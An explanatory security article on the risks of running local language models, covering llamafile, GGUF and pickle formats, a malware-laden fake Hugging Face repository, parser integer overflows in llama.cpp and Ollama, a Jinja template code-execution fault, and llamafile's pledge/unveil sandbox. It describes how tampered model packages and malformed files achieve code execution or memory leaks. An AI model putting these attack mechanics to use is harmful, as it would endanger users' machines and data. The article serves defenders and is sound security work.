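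The AI security company HiddenLayer described one such attack, from May 2026, in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). Somebody had copied OpenAI's description of a genuine model, Privacy Filter, onto a Hugging Face page with a similar name. The copy differed only in telling people to run a program that came with the download. That program displayed fake training output while it downloaded Windows malware in the background. The malware requested administrator rights, then collected browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots and sent them to the attacker.

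The page reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers that number almost certainly inflated, so nobody knows how many people ran the program. Of the 667 accounts that "liked" the page, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. HiddenLayer also found six older pages with nearly the same malicious program under another account. Five had "GGUF" in their names, which suggested that they offered plain model files.

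The program here was a separate script, so this was not strictly a package. But like users of a package, the victims ran a stranger's program to get a model. The final piece of malware took up 1.13 MB, or about 0.03% of the largest package that Windows can run. *Building Trust* (2024) describes language models as "mostly data with some code", in contrast to ordinary executables. A llamafile is also mostly data by size, but that doesn't make it safe, because the harmful part can be this small.

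### Model files that contain only numbers, and some that don't

A model can be distributed as data instead of as a program. A file in the safetensors format, which began at Hugging Face, consists of a JSON header that describes the tensors, followed by the raw numbers. To load the file, a program reads the header and puts the numbers where they belong, and never treats anything in the file as an instruction. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the developers wanted this because the dominant formats at the time could run malicious code.

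Those formats relied on pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects to a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small virtual machine inside Python, which rebuilds the saved object step by step, though people share these files as if they were data. Some instructions look up a Python function by name, and others call it. This lets pickle save almost any object, but it also lets the author of a pickle file run system commands on the computer of anyone who loads it. The commands run while the file is loading, before the user has typed anything to the model. Python's documentation warns people never to load a pickle that comes from an untrusted source or that somebody could have tampered with.

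People still use pickle models despite the risk. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of them contained a pickle model and 21% offered no other format. Almost all the malicious models that researchers have found on the site are pickles, and some stole passwords or gave the attacker remote control of the machine.

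PyTorch, the most popular library for building models, now loads pickles by default through a restricted reader that calls only functions on a short approved list. This reader would have rejected at least one model in 15.4% of the pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues sampled, and some libraries switch it off so that their models keep loading. Kellas and colleagues built a tool that makes a separate list for each library from its source code. In their test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones, more than PyTorch's reader did.

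Kellas and colleagues' general rule is that a format's security depends on how much its operations can express. A safetensors file can express numbers and their arrangement, while a pickle can express calls to Python functions. A package contains machine code, which can express anything a computer can do, so no program that reads the package can make it safe by refusing a few operations.

A file of numbers still needs a program to do the calculations. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) argues that weights-only formats "merely shift the trust problem", because the user has to get the code for the model's architecture from somewhere else. If that code comes from the same stranger as the weights, the user is no safer. With GGUF, the code comes from llama.cpp, which runs thousands of models. The shift seems worthwhile here, because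 the user has to decide whether to trust one well-known program instead of everyone who uploads a file.

Digregorio and colleagues also show that replacing pickle with a text format is not enough to make loading a model safe. Keras, another library for building models, describes a model's structure in JSON, which can't execute anything itself, and has a "safe mode" for loading it. The researchers found that a file could name an ordinary Python function where Keras expected the name of a layer, and that Keras would then call the function, including one that starts other programs. They found six vulnerabilities of this general type in Keras and a second library, Skops. During the discussions that followed, Google's security team told them it no longer regarded safe mode as a security boundary, although the Keras developers continued to repair it.

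A format's safety has to be tested in the software that reads it. Hugging Face and two partners paid the security firm Trail of Bits to do this for safetensors. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the firm found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. The firm did find that missing checks allowed polyglot files, which are valid in more than one format, and the developers added the checks. llamafile depends on its files being polyglot, but in a format for weights this is a defect, because a file that one program accepts as harmless numbers could be something else to another program.

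### The retr0reg report

A researcher known as retr0reg submitted the best-known security finding about llamafile to huntr, a programme that pays people for reporting security problems in AI software. huntr's *A Technical Deep Dive* describes the finding.

retr0reg compared llamafiles containing quite different models and noticed that parts of the opening region, which holds the shell commands, were identical in all of them. It was possible to place other commands there without damaging the rest of the file. When the user started the altered llamafile, the added commands ran during preparation, with the user's permissions. Then the model loaded and worked as usual, so the user had no sign that anything was wrong.

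huntr passed the report to Mozilla, and it reached llamafile's lead developer. The developer was impressed that someone had taken an interest in the APE format but did not consider the finding a vulnerability. huntr more or less agrees, calling it "not a vulnerability per-se". It compares the method to adding a backdoor to an ordinary Windows or Linux program, which malware authors have done for a long time.

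If a vulnerability is a fault that lets someone do what the system's rules forbid, the developer's reply is correct, because no rule forbids a shell script from running the commands written in it. An attacker who can edit the file doesn't need retr0reg's method, since llamafile is open source and anyone can build a version containing whatever they like. But the finding does show that an attacker can alter a finished file without rebuilding it, and that an alteration that works on one llamafile will probably work on others that begin the same way.

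It is also hard to say how this could be fixed. llamafile could check its own contents when it starts, but the person who alters the file could remove the check. Mozilla.ai's *Security* makes the same point about llamafile's built-in sandbox, saying that an untrusted author "could have simply modified it to not do that". Any useful check has to come from outside the package. huntr writes that the change did not set off typical integrity checks, but those checks concern whether the file still has a valid structure and can run. Comparing the file's SHA-256 digest with the publisher's would reveal the change. The sameness of the opening region also helps defenders. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* points out that any difference there is a sign of tampering.

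Many people who download a model don't think of it as software. EleutherAI, a research organisation that helped to pay for the safetensors audit, wrote that security specialists knew all about the danger of pickle but that it was "not common knowledge in the broader ML community". Someone who just wants a chatbot on their laptop is even less likely to think of the danger than someone who builds models for a living. A survey of practitioners by Digregorio and colleagues found that reassuring terms in the documentation, such as "safe mode", strongly influenced how secure they felt. The word "model" may well have a similar effect, though the survey wasn't designed to test that.

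llamafile does give its users a hint, because they have to rename the file or mark it as executable before it will run, whereas a pickle gives no such warning. On the other hand, Hugging Face hosts llamafiles alongside plain weights, and the *Quickstart* guide presents the renaming as a bit of setup. Even huntr's article lists llamafile among "AI model file formats".

Protect AI's *Balancing Velocity and Vulnerability with llamafile* (2025) recommends giving llamafiles the same scrutiny as any other executable. Protect AI ran huntr and sells a scanner for model files, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but the advice is sound and llamafile's lead developer would presumably agree with it. A format for weights can be designed so that a correct reader won't run code from the file. Llamafiles can't offer this protection because they are programs, and a program format guarantees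 only that the program will start. Calling both "model formats" makes it easy to expect the same protection from both.

### The graphics source code

When llamafile first runs on a Mac, it compiles Metal source code stored in its ZIP archive. *llamafile GPU Source Injection PoC*, a report posted on Hugging Face by an individual, describes what happens if somebody alters that code. Apple's compiler builds the altered version, llamafile loads the result, and the added code runs with the user's permissions before the model produces any output. The altered version in the report kept all of the original source, so the graphics module still worked and the model ran normally.

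This is one person's account of a test on one computer, a Mac with an M1 Pro chip. But it agrees with the design that Mozilla.ai documents, and altered source code would very likely have this effect. According to *Supported Systems*, the route exists only on Macs with Apple's own chips, and users can avoid it by turning graphics support off.

The report calls this a remote code execution vulnerability. "Remote" overstates it, since the victim has to download and start the file. An attacker who can alter the source code in a package can also alter the machine code beside it, so the objection to retr0reg's finding applies here too.

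Still, someone who examines only the machine code in the download will miss the malicious part. The main program can be identical to Mozilla.ai's, byte for byte, while the malicious part is text in the archive. The harmful library doesn't exist until the user's own compiler creates it. Deleting the llamafile doesn't delete this library, because llamafile keeps it in a folder outside the package.

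### Whom the user has to trust

A user who gets the llamafile launcher from Mozilla.ai and a GGUF file from an unknown uploader has to trust Mozilla.ai and the programmers whose code the launcher includes, chiefly those of llama.cpp and Cosmopolitan. The user doesn't have to trust the uploader with control of their computer, as long as llama.cpp has no flaw that a malformed model file could exploit. The uploader may still have tampered with how the model behaves. Protect AI recommends this arrangement over running llamafiles from unknown sources.

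If the stranger offers only a llamafile, the user can do the same by copying the GGUF model out with a ZIP tool. In the 0.6 series, according to Mozilla's release notes, a newer launcher could also open an older llamafile directly and use its weights. Mozilla suggested this for people with slow connections who wanted a new engine without another large download. Opening a llamafile this way is also safer, because the launcher treats the package as data and runs none of its code.

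The launcher looks for graphics libraries first in the folder it is in. If the user unpacks a stranger's download there and it contains a library with the right name, the launcher will load the stranger's code. It is safer to keep the launcher in a folder by itself.

If the user runs the stranger's package instead, they have to trust the stranger completely. They depend on the stranger's competence as well as honesty, since malware on the stranger's computer, or a thief with the stranger's Hugging Face password, could have changed the file. The reputation of the model's developer doesn't make the package safe, because a package can contain Alibaba's unaltered weights next to a program that steals passwords. Good answers from the model don't show that the package is safe either, since the model gave good answers in both llamafile demonstrations. Those demonstrations were by researchers and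 were not attacks on the public, but the fake Privacy Filter page shows that criminals already use people's interest in new models to get programs onto their machines.

The last case is an official package that the user downloads from a mirror, a server that offers copies of other people's files. Mozilla.ai built a harmless package, but the mirror's operator, or somebody who broke into the mirror, has altered the copy. This is as dangerous as the stranger's package and harder to notice, because the user has checked who made the file and trusts them. OpenSSF's *CWE-502* covers the general problem and advises programmers to verify that data from a trusted source has not changed on the way. An encrypted connection to the mirror can't verify this, because it only protects the file from changes made after the mirror sends it.

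The user therefore has to trust the mirror as much as Mozilla.ai, unless they can check the file against a digest or signature that comes from Mozilla.ai by another route. A digest on the mirror's page doesn't show that the file is genuine, because whoever replaced the package could have replaced the digest too.

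## When a model file exploits faults in the program that reads it

A trusted launcher can open a stranger's GGUF file without running the stranger's code, but only if it reads the file correctly. The part of a program that reads a file and interprets its bytes is called a *parser*. A parser fault is a mistake in that part that a specially written file can trigger. The worst faults let the file's author take over the program that opens it.

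A model file that exploits a parser fault attacks a legitimate program, whereas in a malicious package the program itself is malicious. Developers can fix the legitimate program. For example, the maintainers of llama.cpp can make it reject a malformed model, which is then harmless to everyone who has the new version. Nobody can patch the llamafile format to stop the shell commands in a llamafile from running.

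Most publicly known faults have a CVE number, made up of a year and a serial number. llama.cpp's maintainers number their builds, as in b5854, and the record of a fault normally lists the first build in which it is fixed.

### From a wrong number to an attacker's code

Many parser faults begin with an arithmetic error. A computer stores a whole number in a fixed number of bits, and eight bits can hold anything from 0 to 255. Suppose a file describes a table with 20 rows of 13 bytes each, and a parser uses 8-bit numbers to calculate how much memory the table needs. The answer, 260, doesn't fit, so the processor keeps only the lowest eight bits, which leaves 260 − 256 = 4. This is an *integer overflow*. The parser reserves four bytes but copies in all 20 rows, overwriting the next 256 bytes of memory.

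llama.cpp uses 64-bit numbers for sizes, and these wrap around at $2^{64}$, or about 18 billion billion. No real model comes near that, so the fault never shows up in ordinary use. But the sizes in a GGUF header are only claims, and a file of a few hundred bytes can claim to hold a tensor that no computer could store.

Overwriting memory usually just crashes the program. But programs also keep the addresses of some of their functions in memory, and if the overwrite replaces one of these, the program will later jump to a location the attacker chose. Operating systems make this harder by blocking data from running as code and by loading programs at unpredictable addresses. An attacker therefore has to reuse code that the program already contains and find out where it is.

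Gerste's *Ollama Remote Code Execution* follows one fault through all these stages. Versions of the model runner Ollama before 0.7.0 read a list of layer numbers from the metadata of certain image-reading models and set one bit in memory to 1 for each, without checking that the layers existed. A number that was far too large therefore set a bit somewhere else in memory. A table of function addresses was within reach, and its unused entries were all zeros, so a model file could fill one of them with any address, which Ollama would call while generating text.

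Gerste's team used this to run system commands, but only in a copy of Ollama they had built themselves. Official releases load at unpredictable addresses, which defeated the attack. Gerste thinks a more elaborate version would work on them, but the team didn't build one. The team reported the fault in May 2025. Ollama's developers had accidentally removed it two days earlier when they rewrote that part in Go, a language that checks such positions automatically.

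The team had first found a different fault in the same program, which copied text from the model file into a 32-byte buffer without checking the text's length. Long text could overwrite the memory after the buffer, but that memory held nothing useful to an attacker. Reports of memory corruption often say that it "could" lead to code execution, but getting from one to the other can take a lot of work.

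### Faults in llama.cpp's GGUF parser

The GGUF parser has had overflows since soon after the format appeared. Talos' *llama.cpp GGUF library gguf_fread_str heap-based buffer overflow vulnerability* (2024) describes one, CVE-2024-23496, in the function that reads strings. Later faults involve tensor sizes.

In CVE-2025-53630, the parser added up the sizes of all the tensors without checking whether the total overflowed. *Root Cause Analysis of CVE-2025-53630*, by t1b4n3, goes through the code. In a simplified version of the fault with 8-bit numbers, a file declares one tensor of 200 bytes and another of 60. The parser confirms that the second starts at position 200, where the first ends. The total of 260 wraps to 4, so the parser reserves four bytes but still treats the second tensor as starting at position 200. Anything that later reads or writes this tensor uses memory that belongs to something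 else.

The parser reserves this memory only if the calling program requests the weights as well as their descriptions. llama.cpp's ordinary model loader requests only the descriptions, since it maps the weights separately. In t1b4n3's demonstration, a small example program from the llama.cpp source code printed numbers from outside the reserved memory. This doesn't show that a chat program would do the same, and t1b4n3 was still working on a full exploit.

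The maintainers added a check, but it didn't cover every calculation in the function. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, another overflow in the same function again made the parser reserve too little memory. The parser then wrote at least 528 bytes from the file past the end of that memory. The attacker chooses these bytes, which makes the fault more useful to them than one that only lets the program read outside the reserved memory.

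CVE-2026-33298 is in the function that calculates the size of a single tensor. llama.cpp checked that the number of weights was below $2^{63}$ but not that the number of bytes fitted into 64 bits. llama.cpp's *Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in GGUF Tensor Parsing* (2026) gives an example with slightly more than $2^{62}$ weights, which passes the check. At four bytes per weight, the tensor needs

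$$2^{64} + 2^{22} \text{ bytes}$$

The first term wraps to zero, so llama.cpp calculates a size of $2^{22}$ bytes, about 4 MB, for a tensor that would take up 18 billion GB.

| Fault | Made public | First fixed version | What researchers have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-23496 | February 2024 | llamafile 0.7 (for llamafile users) | Talos reports that a file can lead to code execution |
| CVE-2025-53630 | July 2025 | b5854 | Reading outside the reserved memory |
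| CVE-2026-27940 | March 2026 | b8146 | The NVD entry describes the overwrite but no attack that uses it |
| CVE-2026-33298 | March 2026 | b7824 | A crash |

The build for CVE-2025-53630 comes from *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), an entry in Mend.io's vulnerability database. The advisory for CVE-2026-33298 came out six days after the NVD entry for CVE-2026-27940 but names an older build, b7824, as the fix. A user who followed only that advisory and installed b7824 would still have had the fault listed as CVE-2026-27940.

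The official severity scores, which run from 0 to 10, are a poor guide to these faults. CVE-2025-53630 and CVE-2026-33298 are much alike, and both require someone to load a model file, but their scores differ. Mend.io gives the first a 9.3, assuming that an attacker can exploit it over a network without the user doing anything. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) lists a 7.8 for the second, assuming that the user has to open a file. For the first fault, GCVE's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) also records the judgement of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that a demonstration exists, attackers can't automate the attack, and the technical impact is partial.

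In May 2026, an AI agent from Nous Research examined the GGUF code and reported six faults, and Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026) appeared the same day. It lists no fixed build or CVE numbers. Its main finding, rated critical, is that a file can set the alignment of its tensor data to any power of two. A very large value would make the parser skip far beyond the end of the file.

Judging by the code in the advisory, the limit is indeed missing, but the rating isn't convincing. Skipping past the end of a file doesn't in itself read or write the wrong memory, because a later read from there fails. The advisory's example file also gives the wrong length for the name of the alignment entry, so llama.cpp would never find the entry. Most of the other findings concern files that make a program run out of memory or crash. One of these affects only the Python tools for inspecting and converting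 GGUF files, which accept a tensor with four billion dimensions, while llama.cpp allows four.

llama.cpp's *Security Policy* rules out reports of this kind. It asks researchers for a working demonstration and at least 90 days to prepare a fix, and it refuses reports written exclusively by AI. The maintainers are volunteers, so their wish to filter reports is understandable, though it may cost them some good ones.

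None of these reports on llama.cpp's parser includes a working attack in which a GGUF file runs its author's code. That is only mildly reassuring, since criminals don't publish their attacks and Gerste's team built a working one from a fault that looked harder to exploit, in a related program.

### Faults in llamafile's ZIP reader

llamafile has a second parser, which finds the GGUF model inside the ZIP archive. Two reports on Hugging Face describe faults in it.

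*Llamafile ZIP Parser Crash PoC* describes a fault in how llamafile reads the header in front of each file in the archive. The header gives the lengths of two fields that follow it, and llamafile adds these to find where the model begins. If the lengths are too large, the result lies outside the file. According to the report, a 132-byte file crashes version 0.10.0 this way, and all earlier versions have the same fault. The type of crash fits this explanation, because it occurs on Unix systems when a program uses a mapped address with no file contents behind it.

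Viridis North's *LLF-002* concerns the directory at the end of the archive. A file can list the directory as having 100 entries when it has one, and llamafile would reportedly then read past the end. The evidence is weaker here because the report gives the test result its author expected but no record of an actual test. A comment in the quoted code also refers to a size check that the quotation omits, and such a check might prevent the extra reads.

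Neither report has a CVE number, a named fix or a reply from the developers. Neither claims that a file could run code.

These faults matter only when a user opens a stranger's llamafile as data with a trusted launcher, because running the llamafile itself already runs the stranger's code. A llamafile opened as data passes through both a ZIP reader and a GGUF parser, while a bare GGUF file passes through only the GGUF parser. Extracting the model with an ordinary ZIP tool avoids llamafile's ZIP reader.

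### A template that ran as code

llama-cpp-python is a library that lets Python programs use llama.cpp. In 2024 it had a fault, CVE-2024-34359, that involved no overflow at all. When it opened a model whose chat template it didn't recognize, it took the template from the GGUF file and ran it with the ordinary version of Jinja2. In ordinary Jinja2, a template can work its way from a harmless value, such as an empty list, to the internals of Python, and from there to the function that runs system commands.

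OSV's *PYSEC-2026-392* (2026) reproduces the original report by retr0reg, the researcher who also reported on llamafile's shell commands. As a demonstration, retr0reg replaced the template in a small Qwen model. When a user loaded the model and sent it a message, the template created an empty file on the user's computer. It could have run any other command. An attacker can rely on this fault far more than on an overflow, which has to hit the right spot in memory.

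Jinja2 has a restricted mode that blocks access to Python's internals, and llama-cpp-python has used it since version 0.2.72. Versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71 are vulnerable. llamafile is not affected because it processes templates with llama.cpp's own C++ code. Separately, restricted templates can still change the text the model receives.

By giving the template access to the whole computer, llama-cpp-python made a GGUF file as dangerous as a pickle.

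### Bleeding Llama

Some parser faults reveal memory instead of overwriting it. The best-known example in local AI software is CVE-2026-7482 in Ollama, which the security company Cyera named Bleeding Llama.

Ollama can convert an uploaded GGUF model to another number format. Before version 0.17.1, it used the dimensions stated in the file to decide how many numbers to convert, without checking how much data the file contained. If a file declared a tensor of 8,192 bytes but supplied only 256, the conversion also read the next 7,936 bytes of Ollama's memory and wrote them into the new model as if they were weights. An attacker could then use Ollama's upload feature to send the model to another server and read the memory there. According to Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), this memory can contain other people's conversations, the standing instructions for other models, and passwords for online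 services.

The attacker needs no password but must be able to reach the server. Cyera counted about 300,000 Ollama servers on the public internet. The advisory doesn't say how many of them still ran a vulnerable version. According to the advisory, Ollama accepts connections from every network by default, but Suiche (2026), in *Bleeding Llama*, links this to a setting that the owner has to change.

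According to the post on Suiche's site, which an AI agent wrote, llama.cpp didn't have the same fault because its parser tracks how many bytes remain in the file and rejects any read longer than that. Ollama's developers had written their own parser in Go without an equivalent check. A year earlier, their move to Go had removed the fault that Gerste found. A safer language helps, but developers still have to check the values declared in a file against its actual contents.

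### Old engines in old packages

Hood and Tunney promised that packaged weights would behave consistently over time. The engine's faults also persist, because a fix in llama.cpp doesn't reach files that people have already downloaded.

CVE-2024-23496 is an early example. According to Mozilla's release notes, llamafile didn't include the llama.cpp fix until version 0.7. A package from January 2024 still has the fault.

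To make updating easier, the project has rebuilt the packages on its own Hugging Face page after new releases, and version 0.8.5 included a tool that puts a new engine into an old llamafile without another large download. But a package doesn't notify users of faults, so they have to find out on their own that a fault exists and that their package contains it.

Users can't easily tell whether a llamafile release includes a particular llama.cpp fix. Help Net Security reported that llamafile 0.10.0 contains llama.cpp "commit 7f5ee54", a label for one state of the source code, but fault records mostly use build numbers. To learn whether version 0.10.0 has the fix for CVE-2026-27940, which became public the same month, a user has to look up where that commit falls in llama.cpp's history. llamafile's release notes for 0.10.0 list 11 changes, and none mentions a security fix. The developers have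 also made mistakes about this. The notes for llamafile 0.8.4 correct an earlier statement that version 0.8.2 had fixed a memory fault in the code that reads grammars, which are rules for the form of a model's answers.

Programs that users install in the usual way are easier to repair. When CVE-2025-53630 became public, the Linux distribution Debian opened *Bug#1109124* (2025) against its copy of llama.cpp and marked it "grave". Debian's security tracker now lists fixed versions for the testing and unstable editions. Users of those editions get the fix with their normal system updates, even if they never hear about the fault.

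Bleeding Llama also shows the value of routine updates. NewMaxx (2026), in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, dates the fixed version of Ollama to 25 February 2026, about ten weeks before Cyera's announcement, so anyone who updated in between was safe before the details came out. But NewMaxx also warns of two faults in Ollama's Windows updater, CVE-2026-42248 and CVE-2026-42249, which could let an attacker run code. A fault in an updater can be worse than the faults its updates fix, because an updater downloads and runs programs. NewMaxx advises Windows users to turn automatic updates off.

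An old engine also lacks any faults that developers introduced later. For example, llama.cpp build b7492, from December 2025, introduced two serious server faults that earlier packages don't have. But an old engine still becomes easier to attack over time, because its faults become better documented every year while the engine stays the same.

Updating helps only if somebody has written a fix. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) reports ten faults in llama.cpp, five of which remained in the build they checked on 1 June 2026. The maintainers had closed several of their reports without fixing anything, so Tokarev and Itach, who work for Cyera, published their own fixes.

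People can end up with outdated copies of faulty code even without using packages. llama.cpp's source code included a sample Android app in which one part could discard the model's working memory while another part was still using it. Tokarev and Itach used this fault to run code with the app's permissions. The maintainers replaced the sample in December 2025, but dozens of projects had already copied it, and each has to replace its own copy.

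### When a fault in a package matters

A parser fault is useful only to an attacker who can get data to the parser. Someone who runs a package with its bundled weights and types their own questions gives an attacker little opportunity to do that. An attacker able to put hostile weights into the package could have altered its program instead, which is simpler and works every time.

The one exception is when an honest packager uses a stranger's GGUF file. If that file exploits a fault in llama.cpp, the package contains malicious data alongside a genuine program, and the package's digest still matches the one the packager published. The packager would probably have run the model first and been attacked too.

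The risk increases when a user opens model files from elsewhere with the package. A llamafile can open other GGUF models, so a user may run a newly downloaded model with an old package. All the GGUF faults above then matter, including those the maintainers fixed long ago.

These programs also process text and images. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-52566*, llama.cpp's tokenizer compared two counts incorrectly before build b5721, so carefully constructed text could make it write past the end of its memory. That text could come from a web page or document that the user asks the model to summarize. Llamafile 0.10.7 fixed a memory error in image parsing.

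A network connection lets other people supply the input directly. LlamaIndex's *llama-index llms llamafile integration* notes that llamafile's web server accepts connections only from the same computer by default. A user can change this to reach the model from a phone or share it with colleagues, but then everyone on the same network can send requests to the engine. Under llama.cpp's policy, people should not use its server on untrusted networks, and faults that merely crash the server don't count as vulnerabilities.

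Some of the server's faults can cause worse problems than a crash. Debian (2026) describes CVE-2026-21869, in which a negative number in a request makes llama.cpp write outside its memory once the conversation fills the available space. There was no fix when the fault became public.

The two faults from December 2025, CVE-2026-43631 and CVE-2026-43632, affect only servers set to unload the model after a period without requests. If the server unloads the model while still processing a request, it keeps using the vocabulary it has just discarded. By then, an attacker may have filled that part of memory with their own data. About once in 100 attempts, Tokarev and Itach got the server to read from an address they had chosen. Taking control of the server would have required further steps, which they didn't carry out. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631* says that the fault allows attackers to run code,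 which goes beyond this demonstration, but that the requests must arrive within a narrow window of time.

A server that accepts connections only from its own computer can still be attacked from the web, because the user's browser runs on that computer too. Snyk's *In Localhost We Trust* describes a fault in Cortex.cpp, the engine of a desktop program called Jan. Its local server accepted file uploads without checking their destination. Browsers let any web page send certain simple requests to other addresses, including the user's own machine, so a malicious page could write files anywhere on the visitor's disk. The fault was in Cortex.cpp, not llama.cpp. But recent llamafiles start their web server by default, even if the user only wants to chat in the terminal, and a web page could try the same approach on any fault that such a request can reach.

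## What a sandbox protects and what it does not

An attacker who exploits a flaw to take over llamafile's web server can normally do anything the user can do. The server itself only needs to read a model, do arithmetic and answer requests. A *sandbox* is a limit that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces on what a running program may do. It can restrict a hijacked server to roughly what its normal work requires.

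llamafile can put a sandbox on itself when it starts. A user can also put one around it, for example by running it in a virtual machine. Both kinds help against faults in an honest program, but only a sandbox that the user sets up helps against a malicious one.

### pledge() and unveil()

llamafile's sandbox uses two functions from OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A program calls pledge() with a short list of the kinds of things it still needs to do, such as reading files, and from then on the system refuses everything else. With unveil(), the program names the files and folders it needs, and it can no longer open any others.

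OpenBSD has both functions built in. Linux has SECCOMP, which lets a program give the kernel a filter to run on every system call (a request to the operating system). These filters are hard to write. *Porting OpenBSD pledge() to Linux* (Justine Tunney, 2022) shows one that uses 14 instructions just to decide which kinds of network connection a program may set up. A filter also has to check the details of each call, because programs use the same call to open a file for reading and for writing. Tunney wrote the filters once and built them into a Linux version of pledge(), which llamafile uses.

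SECCOMP can't replace unveil(), because a filter has access to the memory address of a file's name but not the name itself. llamafile instead uses Landlock, a newer part of the Linux kernel. Any program can use Landlock to restrict itself without administrator rights, according to Salaün's *Landlock* (2026).

On Linux, pledge() needs kernel version 3.5 (2012) and unveil() needs version 5.13 (2021). On an older kernel, llamafile logs that sandboxing is unavailable and keeps running.

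### What a hijacked server can still do

Suppose Alice starts a llamafile with the `--server` option on a Linux computer without a graphics card. By default, llamafile sandboxes itself with pledge(). The model loads inside the sandbox, so the sandbox also covers faults in the GGUF parser. Now suppose an attacker exploits a fault and takes control of the server.

The attacker can't make outgoing connections, because the server can accept connections but not open them. They can't start another program, and they can't change, create or delete Alice's files, though the server can write to any folders where she has told it to save its working state. When she closes llamafile, the attacker's code is gone.

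But the attacker can read every file that Alice can read. Mozilla.ai's *Security* explains that this is deliberate, because which image or web page a server has to open is often unknown until a request arrives. In older versions, the server couldn't open any files once it had started.

*Security* calls the ban on outgoing connections the most valuable restriction, since it keeps an attacker from sending stolen data away. This is convincing if the attack came in a model file or a document, because the attacker's code can read Alice's passwords but can't send them anywhere. It is less convincing if the attack came in a network request, because the attacker is already connected and the hijacked server can put the passwords in its reply. Even with the default network setting, the attacker could be a web page open in Alice's browser. Browsers normally stop a web page from reading another server's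 replies unless that server gives permission, and a hijacked server can give it.

Alice can close most of this gap with the option `--confine-reads`, which turns on unveil(). The server can then read only the llamafile itself, the folders that hold the weights, and a few other locations she has named. It can read everything in those folders, so if she keeps a GGUF file in her Downloads folder, the server can read all her downloads. It is safer to keep the weights in their own folder. The option also doesn't work on some file systems, including two that virtual machines use to share folders with the host computer. In that case llamafile logs the problem and continues with pledge() alone.

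Some features, such as tools the model can use through the server, need outgoing connections, so llamafile lifts the network ban for them. An attacker can then read Alice's files and send them anywhere, so `--confine-reads` matters most when these features are on.

Neither function protects what is already in the server's memory. The attacker can read Alice's conversations and change the answers she gets.

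On Linux, a forbidden system call returns an error and the program continues, so an attacker can try something else, whereas OpenBSD stops the program at the first violation. Tunney's version of pledge() also blocks system calls from any code that an attacker has injected into memory, but attackers who reuse the program's own code, as most now have to, can probably get around this defence.

### Who runs without a sandbox

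The limits depend on how the user starts llamafile and on what computer:

| Situation | Files | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Linux without graphics card, `--server` | Read any | Answer incoming connections |
| The same with `--confine-reads` | Read a few folders | Answer incoming connections |
| Linux without graphics card, `--cli` (one question, one answer) | Read any | None |
| Linux without graphics card, `--chat` | Read, change and create | None |
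| Linux with a graphics library loaded | No sandbox | No sandbox |
| Default mode (chat and server together), any system | No sandbox | No sandbox |
| macOS, Windows, FreeBSD or NetBSD, any mode | No sandbox | No sandbox |

The protection in the `--chat` row is weaker than it looks. An attacker who takes over the chat can't send anything out, but they could add a command to a file that the shell reads whenever the user opens a terminal. The command would then run outside the sandbox.

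The default mode affects the most people. The quick start on the *llamafile* page tells users to run the file without any options, which starts the chat and the web server in one program. llamafile skips the sandbox in this mode because it would block the chat from connecting to the server. A beginner who follows the instructions therefore runs the web server without sandbox protection on every operating system.

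Mac and Windows users can't get the sandbox in any mode. On Linux, loading a graphics library turns the sandbox off because graphics drivers need direct access to devices, which no category of pledge() covers. *Security* acknowledges that a server with a graphics card is "the common production case".

According to *Supported Systems*, owners of Nvidia and AMD graphics cards have to pass an extra option before llamafile moves the model onto the card. But llamafile drops the sandbox earlier, when it loads the graphics library, so Linux users who leave out the option may lose the sandbox without gaining any speed. The option `--gpu disable` restores the sandbox.

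The sandbox mainly protects people who run a dedicated server on Linux without a graphics card. OpenBSD users have it too, but their server can still make outgoing connections. OpenBSD has few users; Tunney cites an estimate of 7,000 from its leader.

### The missing versions

Early llamafiles also had a sandbox, with some of the same gaps. Protect AI noted in 2025 that it was on by default but didn't work with a graphics card. It also seems to have broken some ordinary features, since Mozilla's notes for version 0.9.0 list the change "Make pledge() security not break things".

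Mozilla.ai left out the sandbox and some other features when it rebuilt llamafile for version 0.10.0 in March 2026, Help Net Security reported. Users who updated that spring to get a newer engine with fewer known faults therefore lost the sandbox's protection against the faults that remained.

Mozilla.ai's documentation described the sandbox again by August 2026, and *CLI Arguments and Flags* still listed its options in November. The exact version that restored it is hard to establish, because neither the June notes for *llamafile v0.10.3* nor the August announcement of version 0.10.5 mentions it.

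A package from the spring of 2026 will not have a sandbox unless somebody rebuilds it. Users can check a package they trust by running it with `--server --help`. If the listed options include `--confine-reads`, the package probably has the restored sandbox. Linux also shows whether a SECCOMP filter applies to each running program.

### A hostile file and a hostile author

Suppose Alice's genuine llamafile is running as a sandboxed server, and a stranger's GGUF file exploits a fault in its parser. By the time the file's hidden code runs, the kernel has already restricted the program, and no code inside the program can lift the restrictions. The stranger would need a second fault, in the Linux kernel, to escape them. The same is true if the attack is hidden in a document that Alice asks the model to summarize.

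Now suppose the stranger offers Alice a complete llamafile. The stranger could have left out the call to pledge(), but an attack doesn't require removing anything. Altered shell commands at the front of the file could start a second program and then launch a genuine llamafile, which would sandbox itself as usual. If Alice checked, Linux would correctly report that her llamafile was under a SECCOMP filter, even while the second program was reading her files and sending them elsewhere.

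llamafile's own sandbox is therefore worth having in a package from a trusted source, and its presence in a stranger's package is no evidence that the package is safe.

### Isolation from outside

A sandbox can contain a hostile package only if it is in place before any of the package's code runs. The kernel features that llamafile uses can provide this. Landlock's limits also apply to any program that the restricted program starts later, according to the Linux man-pages' *landlock(7)*. SECCOMP filters are inherited in the same way. A small trusted launcher can therefore restrict itself and then start the package, which cannot remove the limits.

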